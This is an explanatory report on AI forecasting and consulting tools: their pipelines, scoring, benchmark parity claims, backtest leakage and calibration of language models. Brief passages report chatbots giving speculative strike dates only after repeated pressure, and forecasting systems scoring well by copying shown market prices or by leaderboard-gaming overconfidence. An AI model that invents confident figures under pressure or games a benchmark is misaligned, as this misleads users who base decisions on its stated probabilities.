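# Overconfidence, hallucination and manipulation in AI tools for forecasting and consulting

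## How AI forecasting and advisory tools produce a probability

Judgmental forecasting means estimating how likely a future event is by weighing news, history and expert knowledge, usually because there is no long series of numbers to extrapolate. People have done this for decades in intelligence services and forecasting tournaments, and software now does a growing share of it. Much of that software uses large language models, programs that learn to produce text by training on very large amounts of it. A user types a question, such as whether a ceasefire will last until June, and gets a probability, such as 35%, usually with a page of reasons.

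Companies and governments want a probability because plans and budgets can depend on it. A probability can also create false certainty, where the user is more sure of the outcome than the evidence warrants.

Forecasting tools and advisory tools both carry this risk. A forecasting tool takes a question about the future and returns a probability. An advisory tool is a language model that researches and drafts a consulting report or policy brief, where a likelihood may appear only as a phrase like "demand will probably recover". *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (Xu, Tang and colleagues, 2026) makes a similar distinction, surveying systems that contribute to a prediction that can later be scored against the outcome and excluding narrative commentary and report writing. Users can check a forecasting tool's record over time, but a report on whether to enter a new market may contain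 nothing that turns out true or false on a set date. Its reader has to judge it by its facts and sources, which a language model can invent, and such inventions have already harmed some consultancies.

### The tools and their users

Several of the best-known forecasting tools deal with conflict. The Economist's *AI models are being used to predict conflict*, from May 2026, describes two that learn from records of past violence. VIEWS, led from the Peace Research Institute Oslo, has users in the UN Development Programme (UNDP) and the EU's diplomatic service. CAST belongs to ACLED, a non-profit that pays about 150 researchers to track riots, attacks and battles around the world. UN agencies and the Dutch foreign ministry use CAST to see where organised political violence is likely over the next six months. CAST can forecast the number of events of each type. For the Brazilian state of Ceará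 in July 2023, it correctly predicted two battles, four attacks on civilians and no bombings.

Integrated Strategic Forecasting (ISF), from the think-tank RAND, handles broader policy questions. When The Economist asked about Iran, ISF put the chance that the regime would collapse or be replaced by the end of 2026 at 20%, which is higher than many experts would give. RAND produced that figure without classified intelligence or the human vetting that government clients normally get. *Integrated Strategic Forecasting* (Agachi, Pasternak Jørgensen and Hickman) describes the method of the same name, which starts from scenarios. Planners break each scenario into drivers and then into observable signals, turn the signals into questions with a definite answer, and feed the resulting probabilities back into the scenarios. In *Wall Street is gaining access to new catastrophe models* (Naik, 2026),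 Anthony Vassalo of RAND says the results should show policymakers how sanctions or diplomacy would shift the odds.

Verisk Maplecroft, a risk consultancy, sells insurers and investors the Predictive War Index, which estimates the probability of war in a country over the next 12 months. The firm markets it as an aid to decisions about market exposure, continuity of operations and strategic planning. It trained the index on data from 1995 to 2022. Naik reports that the firm then ran a backtest, a trial on events whose outcome is already known, and found that in early January 2026 the index would have given a 66% probability of the war in Iran that began on February 28. One success chosen after the war began is weak evidence of how often the index is wrong.

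Start-ups sell forecasts on a wider range of questions. Vico works for governments, financial institutions and corporations, according to AZ TRT Podcast's *Predictive Forecasting*. Its founder, Anthony Vinci, told Boitnott in *Inside one entrepreneur's mission to forecast the world before it happens* that such forecasts appeal to customers because the difference between a 20% and a 35% risk could change a hedge fund's trade or the staff and money that a company assigns to a problem. Mantic, a London firm, aims to warn businesses and governments of supply-chain disruptions and geopolitical shocks. Its founders are a former Google DeepMind researcher and a machine-learning PhD from Cambridge, according to Tech.eu's *Mantic which claims to forecast global events emerges from stealth* (2025). Cassi AI is best known for its place on ForecastBench, a public test of AI forecasters. Its system led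 the test in July 2026, with a score statistically level with that of superforecasters, people with a measured record of unusually accurate forecasts.

Corrado Scognamillo of the UNDP's crisis-risk unit told The Economist that his team finds only three public conflict models useful, including CAST and VIEWS, and only where fighting is already under way. He considers all of them unreliable for predicting the start of a new conflict.

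### How to score a forecast

The usual measure of a probability forecast is the Brier score. For a single question it is

(p − o)²

where p is the stated probability and o is the outcome, 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. A forecast of 0.89 scores 0.012 if the event happens and 0.792 if it does not. Lower is better, and a tool's overall score is the average over all its questions. Answering 50% every time earns exactly 0.25, so a score above that is worse than no information at all.

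The Brier score, where lower is better, rewards honest forecasts. If an event's real chance is q and the tool gives p, the expected score is (p − q)² + q(1 − q). The second term reflects the uncertainty of the event itself, so no forecast can reduce it, and the first term is zero only when p equals q. Overconfidence therefore worsens the expected score. If events that happen 70% of the time get a forecast of 89%, the expected score rises from 0.210 to 0.246, almost as high as the 0.250 expected from a flat 50% forecast.

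A tool is calibrated when its stated probabilities match how often events happen, so that about 70% of the events it rates 70% likely occur. Its Brier score, a measure of accuracy, depends on both its calibration and how well it distinguishes likely events from unlikely ones.

A tool can be well calibrated without being good at telling likely events from unlikely ones. If 30% of the events in a set occur and the tool gives each of them a 30% chance, it is perfectly calibrated but doesn't help anyone decide which events to prepare for. *Approaching Human-Level Forecasting with Language Models* (Halawi, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) reports a milder case. Its system was well calibrated but had a Brier score of 0.179, compared with 0.149 for the combined forecasts of a human crowd (lower is better).

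### From question to number

UKTN's *AI startup that ‘predicts’ world events emerges from stealth with £3m* (2025) reports that Mantic's sample query was whether Iran would close the Strait of Hormuz. Suppose a shipping company had put that question to a forecasting tool in 2025, with a deadline at the end of the year. Designs differ, but most published ones share the same main steps. These steps can take a lot of computation. *AI forecasting in 2026*, a synthesis of analyses by the forecasting platform Metaculus, reports that prize-winning entries in one Metaculus tournament made about 28 model calls per question, compared with 7 for the rest.

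Before a tool can estimate a probability, someone has to define what counts as "closing" the strait. Forecasting platforms do this with written resolution criteria. For example, a question about SpaceX's Starship in the dataset of Halawi and colleagues resolved Yes only if the rocket left the launchpad intact and under its own power by a stated minute. If the criteria for Hormuz require a formal blockade, but the shipping company is worried about insurers withdrawing cover, even a perfect forecast would not address the company's concern. Some tools also mistake open questions for settled ones and submit near-certain answers, as builders of forecasting bots told Metaculus.

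The tool then breaks the question into sub-questions. For Hormuz, these might cover Iran's own dependence on the strait, the naval forces nearby and what followed earlier threats. Halawi and colleagues added this step because direct searches missed relevant considerations. When asked about an election, for example, the model searched for polls and overlooked campaign finances and the economy. *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation* (Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues, 2026) found that a similar decomposition significantly improved Brier scores. However, if no sub-question covers the factor that will decide the outcome, later steps may never look for it.

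The tool then searches for information. Older systems write a few queries at the start, while newer ones choose later queries based on the first results. *AIA Forecaster* (Alur, Stadie and colleagues, 2025) compared the two approaches for a system built at the investment firm Bridgewater. On ForecastBench questions, the model scored 0.123 without search. Fixed queries through the weaker of two search services barely helped, while adaptive search through the better one improved the score to 0.114. Search made a far larger difference on 64 live prediction markets, where people bet on future events: the model scored 0.100 with search and 0.361 without. A score above 0.25 requires forecasts on the wrong side of 50%, so the model without search was often confidently wrong, presumably because its information was out of date. The sample is small, but the gap is very wide. If a tool's search fails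 without warning, it may still return a probability that looks normal.

A search returns more articles than a model can use, so the tool filters them. In the system of Halawi and colleagues, a cheaper model rated each article's relevance from its title and first 250 words, which cut the cost by 70%, and then summarised the articles that passed. The forecasting model saw only the 15 most relevant summaries. This process can lose a decisive detail from the last paragraph of a report, or a qualifier such as "reportedly". A more serious problem is that a highly relevant article can be false. A false story that Iran has begun laying mines would rank among the most relevant articles.

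The model makes its estimate from the material that remains. Halawi and colleagues prompted it to restate the question, argue both sides, weigh the arguments, and then consider the base rate (how often events of this kind have happened before) and whether it was over- or underconfident. These steps resemble a careful human forecaster's, but the resemblance can mislead. *From Narrative to Auditable Forecasts* (2026) points out that such systems often weigh the evidence in narrative form and then assign a probability without showing how they derived it. A reader can follow every sentence about Iranian oil exports and still not know why the answer is 20% rather than 30%. Xu and colleagues add that a coherent chain of reasoning may not support its conclusion, and that this is particularly hard to detect in forecasting because nobody yet knows the outcome. *LEAP* (2026) proposes a remedy in which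 the model judges separately what each piece of evidence implies and a calculation combines these judgments.

A single estimate is also unstable. Alur and colleagues found that repeated runs on the same question give different answers because one run misses a key fact or uses the wrong base rate, or simply by chance. Tools therefore make several forecasts. The system of Halawi and colleagues makes six, and the Bridgewater system makes ten. Some systems' forecasts are much more independent than others'. Each Bridgewater agent does its own research. *Can LLMs Anticipate Their Cruxes?* (2026) describes a small system in which three prompts ask for an outside view, an inside view and a contrarian view, but all three estimates rely on the same research briefs, with no further searching. An error in the briefs reaches all three estimates, so their agreement is only weak evidence that they are right.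 Some builders combine models from different companies, hoping that the models will make different mistakes.

The tool now has to combine its estimates. If three runs on the Hormuz question give 10%, 20% and 60%, the median is 20% and the ordinary mean is 30%. A third method converts each probability p to log-odds, ln(p / (1 − p)), averages those and converts the result back to a probability, here about 26%. Averaging helps because it lets errors cancel. On ForecastBench questions, Alur and colleagues measured an error score of 0.118 for a single forecast and 0.114 for the mean of ten. Asking a language model to read all ten and settle on a number did worse than the mean, because the model gave too much weight to outliers. Results improved with a supervising model that looked for points of disagreement and ran new searches to resolve them. Its answer replaced the mean only when it reported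 high confidence.

Combining the estimates can hide disagreement, though. Three runs at 25%, 26% and 27% also yield 26%, so unless the tool displays the separate estimates, the shipping company cannot tell whether the runs agreed or contradicted each other.

Many tools then apply recalibration, a statistical correction to the finished probability. The Bridgewater system multiplies the log-odds by about 1.73, which pushes every forecast away from 50%. In the Hormuz example, 26% would become 14%. The correction improves scores on average, but as Alur and colleagues note, it moves a forecast on the wrong side of 50% further in the wrong direction. Some builders also keep the result within set limits. According to *AI forecasting in 2026*, they probably do this because one very confident forecast based on a misreading or stale news item can wipe out a season's gains.

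The user sees only the final figure. The same three runs could have produced 30%, 26%, 20% or 14%, depending on choices the builder made before anyone asked about Hormuz. That 16-point range is about as wide as the gap between Vinci's 20% and 35%.

### The argument about false certainty

The case for worrying about these tools has four premises:

1. The tools sometimes state more confidence than their record supports.
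2. Their inputs can be false without this showing in the number.
3. Users cannot see either fault, and they lean on the number.
4. Their decisions are then worse than they would have been with a more hedged answer, or with none.

If all four claims are true, a tool can do harm even though most of its forecasts are good. But each is a factual claim that could be false even if the others are true.

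Alur and colleagues found that language models tend to be underconfident, giving perhaps 60% to an event whose real chance is 85%, so their system pushes forecasts towards 0% or 100%. Overconfidence may still come from particular models, particular kinds of question, or this correction. False articles could also affect a forecast, because the pipeline filters articles for relevance but doesn't check whether they are true. How much a false article changes the forecast would have to be tested by experiment.

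The third is about people more than software. Scognamillo's team evidently does discount the models' output. A vendor could show its sources and how much its results vary between runs, but it is unclear whether most users would look at them.

The fourth premise is a comparison, and probably the hardest to establish, because it depends on what the user would have done otherwise. A flawed forecast may help a company that would have guessed but hurt an analyst who would have written "we don't know". The other inputs to the decision also matter. Stebbins, Dictus and Gistaro (2026), in *Aligning Forecasting Methods to Support Intelligence Community Analytic Tradecraft*, want forecasting to complement the established methods of intelligence analysts, not replace them. In an office that works that way, people who reached their own view by other means can challenge a bad number before it affects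 the decision.

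## What a forecasting record can show

A tool is overconfident if it states more confidence than its record supports, and the best AI forecasters now have very good records. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*, from July 2026, reports that systems from Cassi AI, xAI and Google DeepMind are statistically level with superforecasters. The institute, which runs ForecastBench, calculated that if a system and the superforecasters were equally accurate, a gap as large as the observed one would arise by chance 41% of the time for Cassi's system and 14% to 16% of the time for the xAI and Google DeepMind entries. Researchers usually want a figure below 5% before they call a difference real. Cassi's system also ranked above the superforecasters on questions taken from prediction markets and forecasting platforms, which no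 named AI system had done before.

AI systems took first, second and fifth place in September's Metaculus Cup, a seasonal contest with hundreds of entrants, according to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*. Jeffrey Liang, who developed the winning system, spent less than 150 hours and a couple of thousand dollars on it. In the spring cup, humans had taken the top two places and a system from the start-up Preseen had come third, according to Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*.

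Both contests ask about events that haven't happened yet, so no system can look up the answer. The tools are also cheap. Hindustan Times reports that a forecast from human superforecasters can cost more than $10,000 and take a week, while the start-up FutureSearch produces one in ten minutes for a few dollars. Few companies would pay for the human version, so without AI most would rely on guesses that nobody scores.

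### What a score of 68.9 means

Every two weeks ForecastBench asks 500 yes-or-no questions. A program generates half of them from public data series, for example whether the Philippines will see more riots than its recent average. The other half come from prediction markets and forecasting platforms, for example whether a human will set foot on Mars by 2030. The two halves count equally. The benchmark then converts the average Brier score B, adjusted for the difficulty of the questions, into an index:

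(1 − √B) × 100

Perfect foresight scores 100 on the index, and answering 50% every time scores 50. Harford (2026), in *AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?*, reports that superforecasters scored 68.9 that autumn, the best specialised AI 68.8, ordinary people 62.8, and language models with no special tuning just over 61. An index of 68.9 corresponds to a Brier score of about 0.097. A forecaster could get this score by giving 68.9% to every event that happened and 31.1% to every event that didn't.

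The index differs from the percentage of questions a forecaster gets right. In *Making Forecasting Scores Easier to Interpret*, Kučinskas, Bastani and Reynolds give the example of a forecaster who puts 51% on everything that happens and 49% on everything that doesn't. That forecaster is on the right side of every question but scores 51.

The index can also move when nobody's forecasts have changed. The superforecasters answered their questions once, in July 2024, yet Kučinskas and colleagues put them at 70.6, 1.7 points above Harford's later figure. In *The Copier Line*, Dominus (2026) explains the drift on the market half of the benchmark, where the superforecasters fell from 80.3 in April 2026 to 75.6 in August. The formula adds back the average difficulty of all the market questions resolved so far, and that average had risen. A vendor that compares its score this month with a rival's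 from last spring is therefore comparing scores on different scales.

### Objections to the parity result

Much of the criticism comes from Good Judgment, which has a commercial interest because it sells superforecasters' forecasts, but readers can still check its arguments.

Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* mainly objects that AI systems keep improving, while the human score dates from 2024 and comes from individuals who worked largely alone and rarely updated their forecasts. Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn't Measure (Yet)* adds that these people faced many questions under severe time pressure, and that about eight of them answered each question. Good Judgment's own projects use 16 or more forecasters, who work together and revise their forecasts as news arrives. The Forecasting Research Institute accepts that the comparison grows less reliable with time, and in July it planned a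 new round with superforecasters for the autumn. The objection rules out any claim that AI matches the best human teams, but it matters less to a company that would not have hired such a team anyway.

The humans and the current systems also answered different questions. Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger note in *How well can large language models predict the future?* that GPT-4.5 shared no questions with the superforecasters, so the benchmark compares them through other models that share questions with each. It adjusts every score for difficulty, so that a poor forecast on a hard question counts less against the forecaster. For market questions, it measures difficulty by the market's own Brier score. A slight error in the difficulty adjustment could easily create or erase a gap of 0.1 index points. Dominus tested whether the superforecasters had received an easier mix of market questions and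 found that correcting for this changed their score by only 0.0006, compared with their margin over the market of 0.0173. That is reassuring for the market questions, which make up half of the benchmark, but the adjustment for the other half relies on a statistical model that Dominus did not test.

A more damaging objection is that systems on the main leaderboard see the market price in the question, usually about ten days old, and can simply repeat it as their forecast. Bastani and colleagues found that GPT-4.5's answers had a correlation of 0.994 with the prices it saw, and that it submitted the exact price on 26 of 122 questions. Dominus calculated that pure copying would score 70.93 on market questions in August 2026. Superforecasters, who also saw the prices, scored 75.6, and Cassi's system scored 76.6. Of 527 entries with enough resolved questions, 442 did significantly worse than the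 price they had been shown, and none demonstrably beat it once Dominus corrected for running 527 tests.

Cassi's system and the superforecasters do beat the price when each is tested alone. Dominus considers separate tests fair because others had singled out both before the analysis began. That argument holds for the superforecasters, who were the human benchmark from the start, but it is weaker for Cassi's system, which the institute had singled out for leading the same leaderboard.

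So Cassi's system probably does more than copy the market price, but many entrants' scores still depend heavily on that price. On market questions, the benchmark's own test models score 68.1 with the price and 51.5 without it, which is barely better than answering 50% every time. Those models can't search the news, so a commercial tool should do better than 51.5. Even so, a company should be careful about relying on a leaderboard score if no market has priced its question.

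Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* quotes a forecaster's warning that, with enough evaluations, some system will pass the human mark by chance. Chance would be a good explanation if only one system were at the top, but it doesn't explain well why systems from three companies all reach about the same level, especially given the cup results.

Metaculus has run a cleaner comparison since 2024. It recruits ten "Pros", forecasters with excellent records on its platform, and gives them some of the same questions as the bots at about the same time. It hides the Pros' forecasts so that the bots can't copy them. Metaculus then combines the Pros into one team and the ten best bots, chosen by their results on other questions, into another. For a yes-or-no question that resolves Yes, the bots' score is

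100 × ln(bot team's probability / Pro team's probability)

so zero means equal and a negative score means that the Pros did better. Metaculus reports these averages:

| Tournament | Bot team against Pros | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Q3 2024 | −11.3 | −21.8 to −0.7 |
| Q4 2024 | −8.9 | −18.8 to 1 |
| Q1 2025 | −17.7 | −28.3 to −7.0 |
| Q2 2025 | −20.0 | −28.6 to −11.4 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | −4.87 to 2.37 |

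A score of −20 is roughly what the bots would get by giving 57% to outcomes that the Pros rated at 70%. At −1.25, they would be giving 69%. In July 2026 Good Judgment still cited the Pros' large lead as evidence against parity, but the Pros held that lead over the tools of 2024 and 2025. In spring 2026 they kept a small edge and were ahead on 64% of the 99 shared questions. When Metaculus ranked the Pros and bots together, nine of the ten Pros beat every individual bot.

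The remaining doubt is about the kinds of question a forecasting record covers. Metaculus Cup questions look about four months ahead, and Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), by a forecaster who works with Preseen, compares such contests to exhibition matches. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* treats AI forecasting skill as settled for standard questions and asks how far it extends to others. The obvious worry is conditional questions, such as how an election result would change the chance of a stock market crash. When the Forecasting Research Institute tested these about a year earlier, AI systems did significantly worse on them than on ordinary questions. RAND hopes its tool will show how sanctions or diplomacy shift the odds, which requires answering conditional questions well.

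A specialised system's record is also weak evidence of how well a general chatbot forecasts. *ForecastGym* (Tao, Li and Fan, 2026) tested five general-purpose models on 144 prediction-market questions, giving each the same search results. The market price had a Brier score of 0.176, better than any of the models, which ranged from 0.208 to 0.244. Changing the search service moved one model's score by up to 0.043, more than the 0.027 that separated the four models in the main comparison. For a buyer, knowing which search service a tool uses is therefore at least as important as knowing which model it runs on.

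### How backtests leak the answer

Live tests take months, so developers often use backtests. Vico advertises Brier scores below 0.15 from its own backtests. Even a score obtained honestly means little unless readers know which questions were used. If 10% of the events in a set happen, a forecaster who answers 10% every time scores 0.09 with no skill beyond knowing the base rate.

A backtest may be misleading even when its builders are honest. The tool has to forecast using only what was known at some past date, but later information can reach it through its search results, its training data or the choice of questions.

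To measure the search problem, Tao and colleagues recorded what four search services returned in September 2026 for questions that were still open. After the outcomes were known, they reran the same queries for 60 of the questions on three of the services, using each service's own filter to exclude later pages. The filtered results effectively revealed the outcome for 43% of the questions with one service, 60% with another and 92% with the third. The true rates are probably a little lower, because the same check flagged 10% of questions in the live recordings, mostly because of facts that were already public or false alarms. Gemini 3.8 Flash scored 0.224 on the live results (lower is better). On two of the filtered sets, the unchanged model scored 0.137 and 0.080, both better than any model or the market scored on live evidence.

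The filters fail when a web page changes but keeps its original date. A sports site, for example, publishes a match preview and later replaces the text with the final score. Many other pages have no date, and one service let those through.

Search engines can also leak information about later events even when every page they return predates the cutoff. Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters*, searched for "wuhan" with results limited to before December 2018. The Wuhan Institute of Virology, which became world-famous only with the pandemic, featured prominently because the ranking reflected what people cared about later.

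The choice of questions can also give away answers. Suppose a developer in 2025 collects questions that have already been settled, and one asks whether Queen Elizabeth will live to 100. She would have turned 100 in 2026, so a Yes could not have been settled yet, and a model given the date of the test can work out that the answer is No. Paleka and colleagues found that at least 3.8% of the questions used by Halawi and colleagues had resolved early in this way and needed no forecasting.

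*Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (2026) describes four layers of defence: a date filter on the search engine, a language model that screens the results for leaks, date limits on other data tools, and a block on websites that host the question itself. This should catch much more than a date filter alone. But Paleka and colleagues point out that screening can also make a tool look better than it is. If an article originally pointed to the wrong outcome and its publisher later corrected it, the screen removes it, so the tool never retrieves the misleading version that a forecaster would have read at the time. Recording search results while the question is open, as Tao and colleagues did, avoids both problems, but the developer must start before the outcome is known.

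Training data is harder to inspect. A model trained on text from after the forecast date may have absorbed the outcome, and a vague memory is enough to distort the score. Zhang and Stadie (2026), in *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting*, model this as a pull towards the truth. If leaked information moves the forecast a fraction w of the way from its honest value to the outcome, the remaining error is (1 − w) times as large and the Brier score (1 − w)² times as large. The share of the error that disappears is therefore

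1 − (1 − w)² = w(2 − w)

When w is one half, the score falls by 75%. For example, a forecast of 60% made without any memory of the outcome scores 0.16 if the event happened. Giving half the weight to a memory of the event raises the forecast to 80% and lowers the score to 0.04.

Developers usually check for leakage from training data by comparing scores on events before and after the model's training cutoff, the date when its training data ends. Zhang and Stadie show that this check doesn't work. They tested five models only on questions that resolved after their cutoffs, where leakage was impossible, and four still showed the decline in accuracy that the check treats as a sign of leakage. Models know more about the period close to their cutoff, so their forecasts get worse with distance from it even without leakage. A better test is to look for a sudden jump in error exactly at the cutoff,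 or to compare the model with one whose training data is known to end earlier. With these methods, they found one sign of leakage in leading models. They found no significant leakage at the tested cutoffs in five models that would have looked suspicious under the usual check, though they could have missed small effects. On present evidence, search results are the bigger problem for a buyer to ask about.

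### What one correct forecast proves

Forecasting companies often advertise with a success story. Vico's *Notes on Iran* (2026) is a good example because it gives dates and numbers. On January 29, 2026, the company raised its forecast of a US strike on Iran within the next month from 35% to 40%. By February 12 the company put the probability of a strike before March 31 at 76%, and by February 19 at 89%, when the prediction market Polymarket stood at 63.5%. The attack came on February 28.

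This was a good call, and Vico made it before the event. But how much should it raise anyone's trust in the next 89%? Suppose there are two possibilities. Either events that Vico rates at 89% really happen 89% of the time, or the company is overconfident and they happen 70% of the time. The attack was likely under both. It multiplies the odds in favour of the first possibility by

0.89 / 0.70 = 1.27

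A reader who had thought the two equally likely should now give the first a probability of 56%. If the true rate were Polymarket's 63.5% instead of 70%, the multiplier would be 1.40 and the probability would be 58%.

Misses are more informative than hits. If the attack had not come, the odds would have been multiplied by 0.11 / 0.30, or about 0.37. It takes about four hits to offset one miss, which is why a record that omits the misses is so misleading.

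It takes about 20 forecasts to begin to tell an accurate tool from an overconfident one. If a tool rates 20 independent events at 89%, about 18 should happen if its forecasts are right and 14 if the true rate is 70%. Suppose a buyer trusts any tool with at least 17 hits. An overconfident tool would still pass 11% of the time, and an accurate one would fail 17% of the time. With 50 forecasts and a pass mark of 41, both error rates fall to about 4%. These figures are for a gap of 19 percentage points, and smaller gaps take more forecasts to detect. In spring 2026, the difference between the bots and the Pros was so small that 99 questions were not enough to show which group was better.

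The forecasts also have to be independent. Vico's post lists three more successes: an Israeli strike, the end of Ali Khamenei's rule as Supreme Leader, and the closure of the Strait of Hormuz. Because they belong to the same war, together they are little more evidence than a single success. Vico says that on March 1, after the fighting had begun, it put the end of Khamenei's rule at 99% and the closure at 98.5%. It calls the closure forecast its biggest divergence from Polymarket, which stood at 35%. But Vico suspects that Polymarket traders were arguing about what counts as a closure, in which case the two probabilities are for different events.

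A company's record also depends on which forecast is scored, and a company that updates every week can always point to its best one. The 89% forecast from February 19 has a Brier score of 0.012. If the 30 days until the attack count as "the next month", the 40% forecast from January 29 has a score of 0.36, which is worse than a flat 50% would get.

The Jerusalem Post ran a less serious test before the war, asking four chatbots for the exact date of a US strike. According to OECD's *AI Models Pressured to Predict US Strike Date on Iran*, they refused at first, and some offered speculative timelines when the newspaper kept asking. The chatbots' dates differed, and one was right. If four chatbots each name a different day in a 30-day window and a strike is certain to fall within it, one of them will be right 13% of the time by luck. A model that names a date only when pressed has no more evidence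 than when it refused, so readers should not treat the date as a forecast.

### Selective reporting and what to publish

The multiplier of 1.27 assumes that readers would have heard about the forecast whether it was right or wrong. If a company publicises only its hits, readers will see a hit whether its true rate is 89% or 70%. The multiplier is then exactly 1, and the story is no evidence for either rate. An overconfident company that makes a hundred forecasts at 89% but is right only 70% of the time will still have about 70 hits to publicise.

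The same selection happens across companies. Hindustan Times reports that a developer at Preseen turned $35 into $1.94 million in seven months on the prediction market Kalshi, the sixth-best return in the market's history. A trader with no skill who bets at fair prices has at most a 1 in 55,000 chance of multiplying their money 55,000-fold. But the story reached the press because the return was among the best of all Kalshi's traders, so those odds are not conclusive evidence of skill. Two of Preseen's bots also finished second and fifth out of 173 in Metaculus's spring 2026 bot tournament. These results are better evidence, because Metaculus would have published them even if they had been bad.

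Leaderboards can reward overconfidence. Paleka and colleagues imagine a test with many questions about US politics, written before a presidential election that could go either way. A system could pick one candidate and answer every question as if that candidate had already won. It would do terribly half the time, but otherwise it would probably rank above every system whose forecasts reflected the uncertainty. Buyers who looked only at the top-ranked system would then choose the most overconfident one.

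A published record tells a buyer something if it contains:

- every question with its resolution criteria, and every forecast with a date before the outcome, misses included;
- a rule, fixed in advance, for which forecast counts when the tool updates;
- a comparison forecast for the same questions on the same dates, such as a market price or a base rate, and whether the tool could see it;
- the number of separate events behind the questions, with a margin of error for the score;
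- the version of the tool, since a new model or search service can change its accuracy;
- separate results by subject and time horizon, so that a buyer worried about wars doesn't rely on a score earned on share prices;
- for a backtest, when the search results were collected and when the model was released.

ForecastBench and Metaculus publish much of this. Vico offers its specific Brier scores and backtest details to customers on request, so outsiders can't check them. A buyer can also collect its own record. The forecast that Astral Codex Ten bought from FutureSearch cost $8, and at that price 200 questions from the buyer's own business would cost $1,600. The buyer would have to write the questions carefully, store the forecasts where nobody can edit them, and wait for the outcomes.

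## Overconfidence: when stated probabilities do not match outcomes

A forecasting tool is overconfident when its probabilities are more extreme than the outcomes justify. For example, it is overconfident if only 75% of the events it rates at 90% happen, or if 12% of the events it rates at 4% happen. An underconfident tool gives probabilities that are too close to 50%.

A single forecast cannot show overconfidence. One in ten events rated at 90% should fail to happen, so a 90% forecast that turns out wrong may still have been a good one.

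Inaccurate forecasts aren't necessarily overconfident, since even a well-calibrated tool may be poor at telling likely events from unlikely ones. *Boldness-Recalibration for Binary Event Predictions* (Guthrie and Franck, 2023) calls forecasts bold when they are spread out enough to help with a decision, and notes that overly cautious forecasts can still score well on calibration. A vendor that advertises only its calibration could therefore be selling forecasts that are too cautious to be useful.

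A report's wording can be overconfident even when its probabilities are calibrated. For example, it may call a recession "all but certain" while putting the probability at 60%. That probability is still calibrated if recessions forecast at 60% happen 60% of the time.

False precision means giving more digits than the estimate supports. A figure of 23.4% is falsely precise if the tool can't distinguish a 23% risk from a 26% one. Rounding it to 25% would barely affect calibration, but the decimal makes the estimate look more exact than it is. In the Hormuz example, the answer ranged from 14% to 30% depending on how the builder combined and corrected three runs, so a decimal place would add no information.

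### Expected calibration error

Researchers usually summarise calibration with the expected calibration error (ECE). They sort the forecasts into groups by stated probability and measure the gap in each group between the average forecast and the share of events that happened. They then average the gaps, giving larger groups more weight:

ECE = Σ (n / N) × |f − p|

Here n is the number of forecasts in a group, N is the total, p is the group's average forecast and f is the share of its events that happened. Suppose a tool has made 100 forecasts:

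| Average forecast | Number of forecasts | Events that happened | Share that happened | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4% | 50 | 6 | 12% | 8 points |
| 30% | 20 | 7 | 35% | 5 points |
| 70% | 20 | 13 | 65% | 5 points |
| 95% | 10 | 8 | 80% | 15 points |

The error is 0.5 × 8 + 0.2 × 5 + 0.2 × 5 + 0.1 × 15 = 7.5 percentage points, or 0.075. In every row the outcomes are closer to 50% than the forecasts, so this tool is overconfident throughout. The formula ignores the direction of each gap, so an underconfident tool could also score 0.075.

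Chance also raises measured calibration error, so a small study can make a well-calibrated tool look miscalibrated. A perfectly calibrated tool that answers 300 questions, spread evenly over ten groups, will show an error of about 0.06 on average, because the share of events that happen in a group of 30 varies by chance. With 100 questions, the average error is about 0.10.

### What a wrong probability costs

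Suppose a hedge costs $1 million and would prevent a loss of $10 million. It is worth buying if the chance of the loss is above 10%. A forecasting tool puts the chance at 4%, which makes the expected loss $400,000, so the company doesn't buy the hedge. But events that this tool rates at 4% happen 12% of the time. The real expected loss is therefore $1.2 million, and going without the hedge costs the company $200,000 more on average than buying it.

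The mistake is hard to notice because 88% of the time no loss occurs and the decision looks wise. It becomes clear only over many decisions. If the company faces 50 such risks, as in the first row of the table, six of them turn into losses of $10 million each, for a total of $60 million. Hedging all 50 would have cost $50 million.

Overconfidence costs nothing if it doesn't change the decision. If the real chance were 8%, the company would be right to skip the hedge even though the tool's figure was only half that. Underconfidence can be even more expensive. If the tool gave 12% and the real chance was 4%, the company would pay $1 million to avoid an expected loss of $400,000, wasting $600,000. Adding caution to every forecast is therefore not a safe fix. A buyer needs to know whether its tool's forecasts are too high or too low near the probabilities where its decisions change.

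### Tests of language models

In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know?*, Nel (2025) tested five models on KalshiBench, a benchmark published in December 2025. The models answered 300 questions from the prediction market Kalshi, all of which closed after the models' training data ended. The prompt told the models to be calibrated. It included each question and its description but no news, and the study describes no search tool, so the models were probably forecasting from memory.

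| Model | Reported calibration error | Average confidence in its own answer | Answers that were right | Wrong when over 90% confident |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.120 | 73.8% | 69.3% | 20.8% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 0.284 | 73.7% | 64.3% | 14.7% |
| Qwen3-235B | 0.297 | 81.7% | 65.7% | 32.4% |
| Kimi-K2 | 0.298 | 79.4% | 67.1% | 31.1% |
| GPT-5.2, extended reasoning | 0.395 | 80.1% | 65.3% | 27.7% |

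Of the 300 questions, 40% resolved Yes, so a forecaster who answered 40% every time would have had a Brier score of 0.240. Claude scored 0.227. The other four scored between 0.339 and 0.433, which is worse than answering 50% every time.

The largest of these calibration errors are probably overstated. Nel asked each model for a yes-or-no answer and then for the probability of Yes. GPT-5.2 answered No 231 times but gave a probability below 50% only once, so it was probably stating its confidence in whichever answer it had chosen. If so, when it was 95% sure of No, the benchmark recorded a 95% chance of Yes and scored a correct forecast as a serious error. DeepSeek, Qwen and Kimi show the same mismatch to a lesser degree, while Claude's probabilities mostly fit its answers. The mismatch also casts doubt on the finding that four of the five models did worse than the base rate.

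The last three columns of the table largely avoid the problem, because they compare a model's confidence in its own answer with how often that answer was right. All five models are still overconfident, by 4.5 to 16 percentage points on average. When GPT-5.2 was more than 90% confident, it was right 72% of the time. That's a serious fault, but much milder than in Nel's main results, where only 34% of its forecasts above 90% came true.

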